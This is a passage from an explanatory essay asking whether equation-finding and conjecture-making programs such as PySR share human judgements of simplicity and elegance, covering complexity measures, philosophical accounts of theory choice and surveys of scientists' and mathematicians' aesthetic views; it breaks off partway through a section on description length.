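# Do machine-discovered equations and theories match human judgements of simplicity and elegance?

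## What do law-finding and conjecture-making programs do, and how could they share our taste?

Since the 1970s, researchers have written programs that search for scientific laws and mathematical statements. A law-finding program takes a table of measurements and returns equations that fit it. A conjecture-making program takes mathematical objects, such as whole numbers or networks, and returns statements about them that may be true. Such programs generate far more candidates than anyone could read, so each needs a rule for ranking them. Scientists and mathematicians also rank equations and theorems, and often defend their rankings with words like "simple" and "elegant". Whether their rankings match the programs' is an empirical question, but it is hard to state properly without knowing roughly how the programs work.

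### From fitting numbers to searching for formulas

In ordinary regression, a person chooses the form of the equation and the computer finds the numbers in it. To fit a straight line, y = a + bx, the computer finds the values of a and b that bring the line closest to the data. If the true relation is a curve, the computer still returns the best-fitting line. Symbolic regression searches over formulas as well as the numbers in them.

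People searched for laws in data by hand long before computers. Johannes Kepler got access to the world's best planetary tables in 1601, and it took him four years and about 40 failed attempts with various ovals to find that the orbit of Mars is an ellipse (Udrescu and Tegmark, 2019, *AI Feynman*). The first program to make much headway was BACON, which Patrick Langley developed in the late 1970s. According to Quanta Magazine's *Powerful 'Machine Scientists' Distill the Laws of Physics From Raw Data*, BACON multiplied and divided columns of data in different combinations until one of them came out constant. Given the planets' periods and distances, it could find that period squared over distance cubed is constant, which is Kepler's third law.

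Current programs search much larger spaces and cope with messier data. In *Introduction to the Special Issue on Symbolic Regression in the Physical Sciences*, Bartlett, Desmond and colleagues (2025) describe physicists using these programs to model deforming metals and dark matter halos, and to replace slow simulations with quick formulas. The article lists the difficulty of defining "simplicity" or "interpretability" objectively as one of the field's challenges.

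### A formula as a tree

Most of these programs store a formula as an expression tree. *On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming* (2026) gives the usual convention: operations sit at the branching points, and variables and constants sit at the tips, or leaves. Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between two masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r as F = Gm₁m₂/r², where G is a constant. With only the four arithmetic operations available, its right-hand side looks like this:

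```
           ÷
         /   \
        ×     ×
       / \   / \
      ×  m₂ r   r
     / \
    G   m₁
```

The tree has four operations and five leaves, so its node count is nine. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes PySR, a widely used open-source program that uses this count as its default measure of a formula's complexity. The count depends on the operator set, the list of operations that the program may use. With a "square" operation, r appears once instead of twice, and the count falls to eight. The count also depends on how the law is written. The component of the force along one axis, Gm₁m₂x/r³, takes thirteen nodes in plain arithmetic.

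Even a tree of only nine nodes has to be found among a very large number of candidates. Ten symbols (+, −, ×, ÷, sin, exp, G, m₁, m₂ and r) can form a billion strings of length nine, most of them meaningless, and each extra symbol in a string multiplies the number by ten. Udrescu and Tegmark point out that testing every string in order of length could take longer than the age of the universe.

### Breeding formulas

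Genetic programming is the most common way around this. It is modelled on natural selection, and *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) traces it to 1985 work by Cramer (not Cranmer, who created PySR), later popularized by John Koza. The program starts with a population of random formulas and scores each one against the data. PySR then selects a small group at random, usually picks the best-scoring formula in it, and makes an altered copy. The copy replaces the oldest formula in the population, and the cycle repeats.

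The change may be a mutation, which alters one part of a tree. For example, changing the plus sign in Gm₁m₂/(r + r) to a multiplication sign yields Newton's law. The change may also be a crossover, in which two formulas swap branches. If the parents are Gm₁m₂/r and m₁ − r × r, exchanging the r at the bottom of the first for the r × r in the second yields Newton's law and m₁ − r. Most such changes make a formula worse, but selection discards the worse formulas, and over many rounds the population drifts towards formulas that score well. PySR also occasionally simplifies the formulas and tunes their constants by ordinary numerical methods.

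The score must measure more than how well a formula fits the data. For any N measurements with no two at the same input x, exactly one polynomial of degree N − 1 or less passes through all of them. This is a line for two points, a parabola (or a line) for three, and a curve with up to ten coefficients for ten. A program that can add, multiply and insert constants can build that polynomial if its formulas are allowed to be long enough. So a formula with zero error always exists, even when the data are random numbers.

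The polynomial is not the only perfect fit. If the measured inputs are x₁ to x_N, the product (x − x₁)(x − x₂)…(x − x_N) equals zero at every one of them. Adding any multiple of that product to the polynomial gives another perfect fit, and these fits differ from one another everywhere except at the measured points. Real measurements also contain noise, so the true law usually has some error left over and fits the data less closely than any of these polynomials. Statisticians call this overfitting, when a formula reproduces chance features of the sample along with the pattern. Udrescu and Tegmark note that it happens in a search over strings of symbols just as it does when tuning numbers.

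Programs therefore need some limit on complexity. Many penalize size. *DeepPySR* (2026), for instance, adds to each formula's error a penalty proportional to its node count. Others set a maximum size, or do both. The tests in *GESR* (2026) allowed no expression longer than 80. The polynomial argument shows that a program must hold back formulas flexible enough to fit anything, but it doesn't show that counting nodes is the right way to do so, or which of two short formulas a physicist should prefer.

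### Programs that propose theorems

A conjecture generator is a program that proposes unproved mathematical statements that may be true. An early relative is Douglas Lenat's Automatic Mathematician, from the 1970s, which Bartlett and colleagues list among the ancestors of equation discovery. A typical generator computes properties of many examples, looks for a relation that holds in all of them, and discards any candidate that has a counterexample. The remaining statements all fit the examples equally well, and most of them are dull. Even though noise is not a problem here, fit cannot separate them, so the ranking depends entirely on some stand-in for what mathematicians find worth knowing.

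### Five words that are easy to run together

The literature on these programs often treats different kinds of praise for a theory as one. *GENSR* (2026), for example, says in a single sentence that formulas with fewer symbols are simpler, more readable, less prone to overfitting and closer to the underlying laws, which are four separate claims.

**Parsimony** is economy. It may be economy of symbols and adjustable numbers, or economy in the things and causes that a theory assumes, and these can conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* gives the case of Neptune. Astronomers could explain the odd motions of other planets by assuming a planet that nobody had yet observed. That added an object to the world and spared them from complicating the laws of motion. (The encyclopedia keeps the word "parsimony" for economy of things and calls economy of statement "elegance".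 It also warns that usage varies, and in symbolic regression a "parsimony" penalty is nearly always a charge on symbols.)

**Unification** means accounting for many different phenomena with one law or a few. For a planet on a circular orbit of radius R and period T, the acceleration towards the sun is 4π²R/T². By Kepler's third law, T² = 4π²R³/GM, where M is the sun's mass. Substituting this into the first formula gives an acceleration of GM/R², which is Newton's law. A program in *Data-driven Progressive Discovery of Physical Laws* (2026) reached the law by combining the same two ingredients. The result is unifying because it also covers falling apples and the tides, which Kepler's formula does not, and a node count doesn't measure that difference in reach.

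**Interpretability** is how well a person can follow, predict and explain what a formula does. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) reports formulas that PySR proposed for the strength of gravity, based on what a neural network had learned about orbits. One was sin(sin(sin(0.07r) + 0.48)). It has eight nodes, one fewer than Newton's law with its constant, but it is hard to see how a physicist could interpret the middle sine. Interpretability also depends on the reader. Cranmer observes that a dilogarithm, a special function common in particle physics, looks ordinary to a particle physicist and very strange to someone who studies fluids. Henri Poincaré made the general point much earlier when he wrote that "everyone calls simple what he finds easy to understand", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Simplicity*.

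**Elegance** is the aesthetic quality that people attribute to a theory, formula or proof. For example, one can add the whole numbers from 1 to 100 by pairing 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, which makes fifty pairs that each sum to 101, for a total of 5,050. Adding the numbers one at a time gives the same total, but people don't usually call that method elegant. Elegance may coincide with parsimony, but it need not. The philosopher of science McAllister argues that scientists use two criteria of simplicity when they choose theories, one tied to a theory's likely predictive success and the other closer to taste, and that treating them as one can cause confusion.

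**Interestingness** is the judgement that a mathematical statement is worth stating, proving or remembering. "Every multiple of six is even" is short, true and clear, but not very interesting. Mathematicians have cared for centuries about a statement of similar length, "Every even number above two is the sum of two primes".

Programs can compute a formula's length directly, so length tends to serve as a proxy for the other qualities people value in a formula, which is defensible in practice. *AutoSR* (2026), reviewing the field's benchmarks, calls size a useful proxy but adds that neither a short expression nor a low error shows that a formula has the intended scientific meaning.

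### Where a program's preferences come from

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner favour one hypothesis over another that fits the data equally well. The term is neutral, since a learner without any bias could not choose among the endless hypotheses that fit perfectly. Gordon and desJardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, illustrate it with toy blocks. A learner sees that a small blue cube stays put on a table and that a small red sphere rolls off. If it describes blocks by size and colour, it may conclude that small blue things are stable, whereas if it describes them by shape, it concludes that cubes are. Both conclusions fit what it has seen and differ only on a new block such as a small blue sphere, which is stable according to the first but not the second.

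Gordon and desJardins distinguish biases that limit what a learner can express from biases that set the order in which it searches. A bias's origin matters more for comparing machine taste with human taste. An inherited bias is one that people supplied through design choices, example formulas or training text. A novel bias arises from the search or learning procedure without anyone having chosen it as a scientific preference.

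Inherited biases are easy to find. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, recovered Newton's law of gravitation from 30 years of solar-system data. They trained a neural network to predict the motions, then used PySR to search for a formula that matched the forces the network had learned. They acknowledge building in Newton's second and third laws of motion, spherical symmetry, a helpful choice of coordinates, and a search that favours simple expressions. They also allowed only the four arithmetic operations, so the search could not have produced a formula with nested sines, however well it scored.

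Novel biases are harder to find. A search that works by small changes can reach some formulas far more easily than others of the same length and accuracy. Cranmer gives the example of x × x − x × x, which equals zero but is one mutation away from x × x − x × y. A program that simplified at every step would remove the first expression, making certain formulas harder to reach. Its results would then be biased against those formulas, even though no scientist intended it. For this reason, PySR simplifies only occasionally.

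The two are hard to tell apart from the output alone. Quanta Magazine reports that Roger Guimerà and Marta Sales-Pardo found that an earlier program, Eureqa, could return a completely different formula after a slight change to their data. That looks like an accident of the search, but the replacement they built on stricter statistical principles also sometimes returned several equally good formulas, and they traced this to noise in the data.

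### Three ways to match

A machine could match human judgement by choosing the same equation or theory, by ranking the candidates in the same order, or by ranking them for the same reasons. The rediscovery of gravitation is a clear case of the first. PySR tested over a hundred million formulas, and the highest-scoring one had the form of Newton's law, which physicists would also choose.

Even with that result, the scoring rule's ranking of the other equations could still differ greatly from physicists' ranking. Lemos and colleagues plotted seven of the candidate equations. Agreement on the best one leaves 720 possible orders for the other six, and nobody asked physicists to rank them. This matters in practice because a scientist working on an unsolved problem does not know the right answer and has to choose from the list. Lemos and colleagues say that the scoring rule needs more study and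 that it should express what the scientist wants from an equation.

Two judges who both value accuracy and brevity can still rank formulas differently, because one will give up more accuracy for a shorter formula. Judges with different reasons can also produce similar rankings. A program that counts nodes and a physicist who looks for meaning will do so whenever the meaningful formulas happen to be the short ones.

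The evidence therefore comes in different kinds. Rediscoveries of known laws test whether a program and people choose the same best formula, though inherited biases usually help the program do so. To test whether they rank formulas the same way, researchers have to ask people to rate or choose among formulas, or compare a program's scores with the theorems that mathematicians decided to keep. Shared reasons are the hardest to test for, because the reasons behind a choice show only when a formula has one virtue but lacks another that usually accompanies it. The nested sines are such a case, since they have eight nodes to Newton's law's nine and would rank above it on size alone.

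## What do scientists and mathematicians say they value in a theory?

Philosophers have tried to describe what scientists want from a theory, and more recently a few researchers have surveyed large numbers of scientists and mathematicians. Both kinds of work give a fair idea of which qualities people prize, but a much poorer idea of how much of one quality they would give up for another. Nobody can look up how much accuracy a physicist would give up for a shorter formula, as anyone with a program's code can do for the program.

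### Five virtues without fixed weights

In his 1977 essay *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn named five characteristics of a good theory. It should be accurate, meaning that its consequences agree with existing experiments and observations. It should be consistent, both with itself and with accepted theories of related matters. It should have broad scope, reaching well beyond the facts that prompted it. It should be simple, in the sense that it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise look isolated and confused. And it should be fruitful, leading scientists to new phenomena or to connections they had missed among old ones. Simplicity in Kuhn's sense has little to do with length, and is closer to unification than to anything a node count measures.

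Kuhn accepted the list as standard, but reasonable people apply each virtue differently, and the virtues conflict. Even accuracy can favour different theories, depending on which facts are considered. The oxygen theory of combustion accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions, which the older phlogiston theory had scarcely attempted. But the phlogiston theory, unlike the oxygen theory, could explain why metals resemble one another more than their ores do, so chemists had to decide which facts mattered more.

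Astronomers faced a harder choice between Ptolemy's earth-centred system and Copernicus's sun-centred one. Copernicus's system was no more accurate until Kepler overhauled it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Consistency favoured Ptolemy, because the physics of the day relied on a stationary earth to explain falling stones and water pumps. Simplicity favoured Copernicus, but by only one measure. Computing a planet's position took about as much work in either system, but Copernicus needed only one circle per planet, rather than Ptolemy's two, to explain just the broad pattern of the motions, such as the planets' occasional backward drift against the stars. Kuhn notes that professional astronomers, whose job was computation, would not naturally have counted circles. That kind of simplicity did weigh heavily in Kepler's and Galileo's choice.

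Kuhn also held that two scientists can accept the same virtues but weight them differently, and so choose different theories. He wrote that there is "no neutral algorithm for theory choice". As an invented example, suppose theory A scores 9 out of 10 for accuracy and 4 for simplicity, while theory B scores 6 and 8. A scientist who gives accuracy 70% of the weight and simplicity 30% would prefer A, by 7.5 to 6.6. A colleague who gives accuracy 55% and simplicity 45% also puts accuracy first, but would prefer B, by 6.9 to 6.75.

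This matters for interpreting Schindler's (2022) survey of natural scientists, social scientists and philosophers, in *Theoretical Virtues*. The three groups ranked the virtues in very similar orders. Schindler takes this to mean that theory choice is much more determinate than philosophers have sometimes suggested. The similarity is good evidence that people's tastes are not random. But a ranking leaves out how much more one virtue matters than another, and the two scientists in the example share a ranking. Unless people always put accuracy before simplicity, however small the difference in accuracy, a shared ranking still leaves many choices open.

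Schindler's groups ranked the virtues in much the same order but disagreed about why simplicity matters. Social scientists in particular treated it as a reason to believe a theory, while philosophers did not.

### Fewer symbols or fewer things

Astronomers had kept Newton's laws intact by assuming that Neptune existed, and they tried the same approach when Mercury's orbit failed to match Newton's predictions. They proposed an unseen planet close to the sun, Vulcan, which turned out not to exist. Einstein's general relativity later accounted for the orbit with one fewer object, but its equations are far more complicated than Newton's.

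Philosophers call simplicity of form syntactic parsimony and assuming fewer things ontological parsimony, but it isn't always obvious which kind a theory offers. Copernicus used one fewer circle per planet, which looks like a simplification of form if the circles are devices for calculation. For astronomers who believed that real spheres carried the planets, it also meant assuming fewer things.

All three of Schindler's groups preferred syntactic parsimony (fewer and simpler basic principles) to ontological parsimony (fewer things assumed to exist). This is mildly encouraging for symbolic regression, since a program can count the symbols in a formula but usually has no record of what the formula assumes to exist. But a symbol count doesn't directly measure syntactic parsimony, because a theory with few principles can still have very long formulas. Newton's laws are short, for example, but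 the formulas that astronomers derived from them for the moon's motion have hundreds of terms.

### Explanation as unification

Two of Kuhn's virtues, scope and simplicity, concern covering many facts with one theory. Some philosophers have argued that this is what explaining consists of.

Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, proposed that science increases understanding by reducing the number of separate facts that people have to accept as given. Before the kinetic theory of gases, for example, the relation between a gas's pressure and volume, the rate at which gases diffuse and the heat they absorb were unconnected regularities. The theory lets physicists derive all three from the mechanics of moving molecules.

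The main difficulty is how to count statements. Joining Boyle's law for gases and Kepler's third law with the word "and" gives one statement from which both laws follow, but it explains neither. Friedman's remedy was to count statements separately when a person could have sufficient grounds for accepting one without having sufficient grounds for the other. The joined statement then counts as two. But the remedy also rules out good explanations that draw on several independent laws. To explain why a gas cools as it pushes out a piston in an insulated cylinder, a physicist uses the gas law and the conservation of energy. Each has its own evidence, so by Friedman's count the pair is no better an explanation than Boyle's and Kepler's laws joined by "and".

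Kitcher's *Explanatory Unification* (1981) kept the idea of unification but changed what to count. Kitcher counts patterns of argument, which are something like forms with blanks to fill in. A common pattern in evolutionary biology is that if two groups of organisms descend from the same ancestors, the ancestors had a certain trait, the trait is heritable, and nothing intervened to change it, then both groups have it. A biologist can fill in whales and bats as the groups and milk production as the trait, and can reuse the pattern for many others. The best set of patterns yields the most conclusions from the fewest patterns. The patterns must also be strict, meaning that they limit what can fill the blanks. Otherwise "God wanted it to be so, therefore it is so" would count as the best pattern, since it fits every fact.

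A theory of explanation also has to deal with some well-known puzzles, which Kitcher describes in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*. If the sun stands at an angle θ above the horizon, a flagpole of height h casts a shadow of length s = h/tan θ. The same equation gives h = s × tan θ. The pole's height explains the shadow's length but not vice versa, and the algebra does not show this difference. In another puzzle, a magician casts a spell on some table salt, which then dissolves in water. All "hexed" salt dissolves in water, but the spell does not explain why this salt dissolved.

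Unification handles the hexed salt example well, because a pattern that covers all salt makes a separate pattern for hexed salt redundant. Kitcher treats the flagpole example similarly. People already explain the sizes of objects by how the objects were made or grew, and that pattern also applies to objects in the dark, which cast no shadows. Deriving heights from shadows therefore adds a pattern without covering anything new.

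The answer works less well where neither direction has that advantage. An astronomer can use Newton's laws to calculate next year's planetary positions from this year's, or this year's from next year's. The two patterns are equally strict and yield equally many conclusions. Most people would still say that the earlier positions explain the later ones, not the reverse. This is the main difficulty for Kitcher's account, because it suggests that explanation depends on causes, which counting patterns does not capture. The account also has a weighting problem much like Kuhn's, since nobody has said how many extra conclusions would justify one extra pattern.

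### What physicists and biologists find beautiful

Philosophers argue from selected cases, and working scientists might not share their intuitions. The largest survey of scientists' views on aesthetics is Work and Well-Being in Science, led by the sociologist Brandon Vaidyanathan. *Beauty is truth* (Spencer, 2022) reports its results for Theos, a British think tank on religion and society. Between May and September 2021, the researchers approached 22,840 scientists, mostly physicists and biologists, at 233 universities and institutes. They received 3,442 completed surveys (a response rate of 15.2%), of which 1,345 came from India, 925 from the UK, 637 from Italy and 535 from the US. They also interviewed 215 scientists. The invitation described a study of work and well-being so that the survey would not attract only people who care about beauty.

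Among the UK scientists, 76% said they encounter beauty in the phenomena they study and 62% in scientific theories. Across all four countries, only 3% chose none of the listed places. These figures record where scientists encounter beauty, so a biologist who admires cells under a microscope counts towards the 76% even if they have never preferred one theory to another for its beauty.

The survey also asked which qualities scientists associate with beauty in their work. Some of the answers differed sharply by discipline:

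| Quality | Physicists | Biologists |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | 68% | 43% |
| Symmetry | 61% | 29% |
| Complexity | 37% | 54% |
| Pleasing colours or shapes | 21% | 40% |
| Elegance | 65% | 54% |
| Hidden order or patterns | 63% | 57% |
| Inner logic of systems | 62% | 58% |

A search that rewards short, symmetrical formulas therefore fits the stated preferences of physicists better than those of biologists, but even for physicists the match is loose. The percentages of physicists who chose simplicity and complexity add up to 105%, so at least 5% must have chosen both. One interviewed physicist gave a possible reason, saying that the more complexity and simplicity differ, the more beautiful the result is. On that view, a short formula for something that was never puzzling has little beauty, and a program's score would not reflect this if it were based only on the formula.

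Another physicist's example of theoretical beauty was a mug sold at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. It is printed with the central equation of the Standard Model, which describes the known elementary particles and most of their interactions. The equation fits on a mug because physicists use notation that packs many terms into a few symbols. Written out in elementary operations, it would have an enormous node count.

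One item in the survey came close to asking how physicists weigh beauty against accuracy. It presented the physicist Paul Dirac's claim that beauty in one's equations matters more than having them fit experiment. Of the physicists surveyed, 70% disagreed and 9% agreed, so most of them put accuracy above beauty when they have to choose. Symbolic regression usually works the same way, in that a formula has to fit reasonably well before its brevity helps it.

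### Mathematicians' adjectives for proofs

Mathematicians can't weigh beauty against fit with experiment, and many have linked beauty to simplicity. Michael Atiyah called elegance "more or less synonymous with simplicity". Inglis and Aberdein (2014), in *Beauty Is Not Simplicity*, tested the link with 255 mathematicians (146 PhD students, 23 postdocs and 86 faculty). Each thought of a proof they had recently read or refereed and rated, on a five-point scale, how accurately each of 80 adjectives described it.

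Inglis and Aberdein then used factor analysis to find adjectives whose ratings rose and fell together, as they would if they partly reflected the same underlying quality. The ratings of proofs mostly reflected four independent dimensions, which Inglis and Aberdein named aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision. (A fifth only picked out adjectives, such as "crude" and "careless", that hardly anyone applied to their proof.) "Beautiful" and "elegant" belonged to the aesthetic dimension, along with "striking", "ingenious" and "deep". "Simple" belonged to intricacy, as the opposite of "dense" and "difficult".

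In direct correlations, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, "beautiful" and "elegant" scored 0.75, the highest of any pair among the 80 adjectives. "Beautiful" and "simple" scored 0.078, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and "elegant" and "simple" scored 0.148. "Minimal", perhaps the adjective closest to the idea of a low node count, correlated with "beautiful" at only 0.12, compared with 0.57 for "enlightening".

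Inglis and Aberdein suggest that memory misled Atiyah and others. Simple sentences are easier to remember, and if the same is true of proofs, the beautiful proofs that come to mind will tend to be simple. They also reject the idea that "simple" has two senses, one admiring and one dismissive. They argue that simple proofs can be beautiful or dull, as one would expect if beauty and simplicity were independent.

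That seems right, but the study could have missed a weaker link between simplicity and elegance, because the mathematicians rated proofs of different theorems. Easy theorems tend to have simple proofs and to be a little dull, while deep theorems often need intricate proofs. This could hide a real preference for the simpler of two proofs of the *same* theorem. Choosing between equations in symbolic regression is more like choosing between proofs of the same theorem, since the candidates all describe the same data. The study is therefore strong evidence against treating "elegant" as another word for "short", but weaker evidence against the view that people like brevity when everything else is equal.

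### Why choices are needed as well

People are also unreliable at reporting the reasons for their judgements. Inglis and Aberdein cite an experiment in which participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces and then explained their choice. Sometimes the experimenters secretly handed them the other photograph before they explained. About three-quarters of the time the participants didn't notice, and many gave detailed reasons for a choice they had not made. A mathematician who says "I liked it because it was simple" may likewise be mistaken about the reason.

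Ratings are less suspect than the reasons people give for them, but they also depend on things other than what is being rated. In a later experiment, reported in *Are Aesthetic Judgements Purely Aesthetic?*, Inglis and Aberdein showed mathematicians a proof with or without details of where it had appeared. Pure mathematicians gave it higher aesthetic ratings when they believed it came from *Proofs from the BOOK*, a collection of supposedly beautiful proofs. In *Does understanding moderate aesthetic appraisals of proofs?*, Kinnear and Inglis gave undergraduates Georg Cantor's proof that the numbers between 0 and 1 cannot be put in a list. Students who said they understood the proof well tended to rate it higher, but ratings had almost no relation to students' scores on a comprehension test or the quality of their written summaries. If the same holds for formulas, asking people whether a formula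 is clear will partly measure whether they feel they understand it.

Studying the words people use unprompted avoids some of these problems. Inglis and Aberdein (2014) also collected the adjectives that mathematicians most often apply to proofs on MathOverflow, a website where they discuss research questions. Many were plain descriptions, such as "short", "direct" and "new". But how often people mention a quality doesn't show what they would give up for it.

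Scientists' choices between theories can reveal how much weight they give each value, provided the theories differ in known ways. Kepler's and Galileo's preference for Copernicus is informative because accuracy did not separate his system from Ptolemy's and consistency favoured Ptolemy's. Other considerations, including Copernicus's use of fewer circles, must therefore have counted for a lot. Measured scores make the inference exact. In the earlier example, a scientist who picks theory A must be giving accuracy more than four-sevenths (about 57%) of the weight, and one who picks B must be giving it less. Choices between further pairs of theories with different scores would narrow the range until we could compare the scientist's weights with those in a program's code.

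## How do equation-finding programs measure simplicity?

Anyone can look up how a program trades accuracy for brevity, but they usually have to check several settings. One sets how the program measures a formula's complexity, another sets how much complexity matters during the search, and a third sets how the program picks its final formula. Researchers have chosen all three in different ways. Aldeia (2025) observes in *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* that researchers use "size", "complexity" and "simplicity" interchangeably and often calculate them differently.

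### Counting nodes

Node count is quick to compute, and nobody has to decide which operations are hard to understand. However, a tangent adds one node, the same as a plus sign. *Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Emulation of Proton Collective Flow* (Cox, Grundler and Li, 2026) gives 2x + 3 and x²/y as expressions of comparable complexity. 2x + 3 has five nodes, and x²/y has four if squaring is a single operation.

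Cranmer argues that the best definition of simplicity is whichever one makes formulas most interpretable to the user, and PySR lets users replace the count with their own measure. According to PySR's *API Reference*, a user can count a sine as two and a plus sign as one, set a separate complexity for constants, or give some variables a higher complexity than others. PySR can therefore follow a scientist's taste quite closely, but only if the scientist can first express that taste in numbers.

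### Depth, weights and nesting

Tree depth is the number of levels from the top of the tree to its furthest leaf. Newton's law of gravitation has four levels, while the nested sines that PySR produced for gravity, sin(sin(sin(0.07r) + 0.48)), have six. Newton's law is therefore simpler by depth, even though it has more nodes.

Depth depends on how an expression is bracketed. For example, (a + b) + (c + d) has three levels and ((a + b) + c) + d has four, although they are the same sum with the same seven nodes. PySR sets no depth limit unless the user asks for one. Users can also forbid particular nestings, such as a sine inside a sine.

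Other measures combine depth with weights for the operations. Kommenda, Beham and colleagues (2021), in *Complexity Measures for Multi-Objective Symbolic Regression*, start from two formulas, e^(sin √x) and 7x² + 3x + 5. The exponential has four nodes and the quadratic has nine (with a single plus joining its three terms), yet most people would find the quadratic easier. Their measure works upwards from the leaves:

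- A constant scores 1 and a variable scores 2.
- A sum or difference adds the scores of its parts.
- A product or quotient adds 1 to the score of each part and multiplies the results.
- A square or square root squares the score of what is inside it.
- A sine, cosine, tangent, exponential or logarithm raises 2 to the power of the score inside it.

In e^(sin √x), the variable scores 2, the root makes it 4, the sine makes it 2⁴ = 16, and the exponential makes it 2¹⁶ = 65,536. The quadratic scores 10 + 6 + 1 = 17. (The general definition printed in the paper differs slightly from its worked example, on roots and products. These rules follow the example.)

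Kommenda and colleagues then ran a genetic programming system 50 times on each of nine problems with each of four complexity measures. Accuracy mostly did not differ significantly between the measures. But on one problem, whose true formula was a sum of products, the average error on new data was 0.30 with the new measure and 0.56 with node count. On another, whose true formula multiplied an exponential by several sines and cosines, the average error was 0.82 with the new measure and 0.02 with node count, though the results varied so much between runs that a few very bad ones probably account for most of that gap. The new measure also produced longer formulas than node count on all nine problems, because adding another plain term increases the measured complexity only slightly. The choice of complexity measure thus affects which formulas the search reaches, as well as how the program ranks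 them afterwards.

William La Cava and colleagues proposed a gentler recursive measure in 2019, which Aldeia describes. Each operation has a weight c that stands for how hard people find it to understand, and the complexity of a node is

C(node) = c × (sum of the complexities of its branches).

Each operation multiplies the score of everything below it, so a difficult operation near the top of a deep tree raises the total score sharply. The rule can also give simple formulas high scores. Suppose every variable scores 1 and a plus sign has weight 2. In ((a + b) + c) + d, the innermost sum scores 2 × (1 + 1) = 4, the next 2 × (4 + 1) = 10, and the whole formula 2 × (10 + 1) = 22. Written as (a + b) + (c + d), the same sum scores 16. Aldeia notes that programs can avoid the problem by letting a plus sign take more than two branches. With four branches, the sum scores 8.

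The weights are supposed to reflect what people find difficult, but they are arbitrary positive numbers that a programmer picks. Testing whether such measures match what people understand requires experiments on people.

### Measuring the curve instead of the notation

All of these measures depend on how a formula is written. The expression x + x × x − x × x has nine nodes, but it equals x, which has one. Vladislavleva, Smits and den Hertog (2009), in *Order of nonlinearity as a complexity measure*, proposed measuring the shape of the formula's graph instead. A formula's order of nonlinearity is roughly the lowest degree of polynomial that approximates it well enough. Both expressions have order 1 because their graph is a straight line.

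A formula's order of nonlinearity depends on the range of the data. Between −0.1 and 0.1, sin(x) differs from x by less than 0.0002, so for most purposes it has order 1. Between 0 and 20 it has six turning points, which only a polynomial of degree seven or more can match. This dependence on range suits the measure's purpose, which was to find models with smoother surfaces that behave better beyond the data. It suits physics less well, because the sine in a pendulum's equation is part of the same law whether the measured swings are small or large. Kommenda and colleagues consider the measure a fairly accurate guide to complexity but slow to compute, and Aldeia reports that few researchers have adopted it.

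### Choosing one formula from the front

Whatever measure it uses, a program must weigh complexity against error. The traditional way is to minimize

error + λ × complexity,

where λ is a number that the user sets. It has no natural value, because error and complexity have different units. If a researcher switches from metres to centimetres, the squared errors grow by a factor of 10,000 and the same λ counts for almost nothing.

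PySR sets λ to zero by default. During the search, it instead multiplies a formula's error by a factor that grows with the number of recent formulas of the same complexity. If the population fills up with fifteen-node formulas, for example, they become less likely to survive. Cranmer introduced this to keep the search exploring both short, rough formulas and long, accurate ones, and it does not in itself favour the short ones.

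The search produces a Pareto front, the list of formulas that no other formula beats on both accuracy and simplicity. In practice, the front holds the most accurate formula at each complexity, as long as that formula improves on all the shorter ones. Desmond (2025) points out in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* that every formula on the front is "the best" by this standard, and that the front gives users no way to decide how much accuracy an extra node should add. Users choose the formula they find most attractive, decide on a size in advance, look for the size at which error on new data starts to rise, or make up a rule that combines accuracy and simplicity. Desmond objects that none of these methods has a rigorous justification, and that the choice of method can radically change the result.

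PySR's rule gives each formula on the front a score:

score = −(change in ln error) / (change in complexity),

with both changes measured from the previous formula on the front. A high score means that the error fell steeply for each node added. Taking the logarithm removes the problem with units, since changing from metres to centimetres adds the same amount to every log error and leaves the differences alone. An invented front shows how the rule works:

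| Nodes | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | none |
| 3 | 40 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 1.68 |
| 7 | 1.0 | 0.17 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.05 |

PySR has three settings for choosing a formula, and here each picks a different one from the same search. The "accuracy" setting takes the formula with the lowest error, which has nine nodes. The "score" setting takes the one with the highest score, which has five. The default, called "best", takes the highest-scoring formula among those whose error is at most 1.5 times the lowest. That limit is 1.35 here, and the five-node formula's error is slightly above it, so PySR returns the formula with seven nodes.

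Cranmer calls the choice of selection criteria "somewhat arbitrary", and he compared PySR with other programs by looking at whole fronts to avoid depending on it. Working scientists have to choose, because they need a formula to use. Cox and colleagues wanted quick substitutes for slow simulations of colliding atomic nuclei. They ran PySR 25 times and recorded both the most accurate formula and PySR's "best" one from each run. They then discarded formulas that went to infinity within the range of the data, compared the accuracy of the rest, and preferred the simpler when accuracy was similar. If a choice remained, they took the formula whose surface looked most like a neural network's predictions, and then the one that appeared most consistently across runs. In a few cases they let accuracy override the score.

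These criteria are sensible, and most of them concern things that PySR's score leaves out. The score can also determine which quantities appear in a formula. In one case, Cox and colleagues tried to use two measurable features of a collision to infer how readily protons and neutrons scatter off one another in nuclear matter, but the chosen formula included only one of them. They suggest that because the features were strongly correlated, adding the other improved the fit too little to justify the extra nodes.

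### Description length

Desmond instead measures error and complexity in the same unit, so no exchange rate between them is needed. Someone sending a table of measurements could send every number, or send a formula together with the small errors it leaves. If the formula is good, the second message is shorter. The length of that message is the description length of the data under the formula, and the best formula makes it shortest. The message grows if the formula is so crude that it leaves large errors or so elaborate that it takes too long to state.

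The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. Desmond adds up three costs.

Describing a formula's **structure** takes k ln n nats, where k is the number of nodes and n is the number of distinct symbols among them. There are nᵏ ways to fill k places from n symbols, so specifying one takes ln(nᵏ) = k ln n nats. If simplifying the formula has introduced whole numbers, each adds its logarithm to the total.

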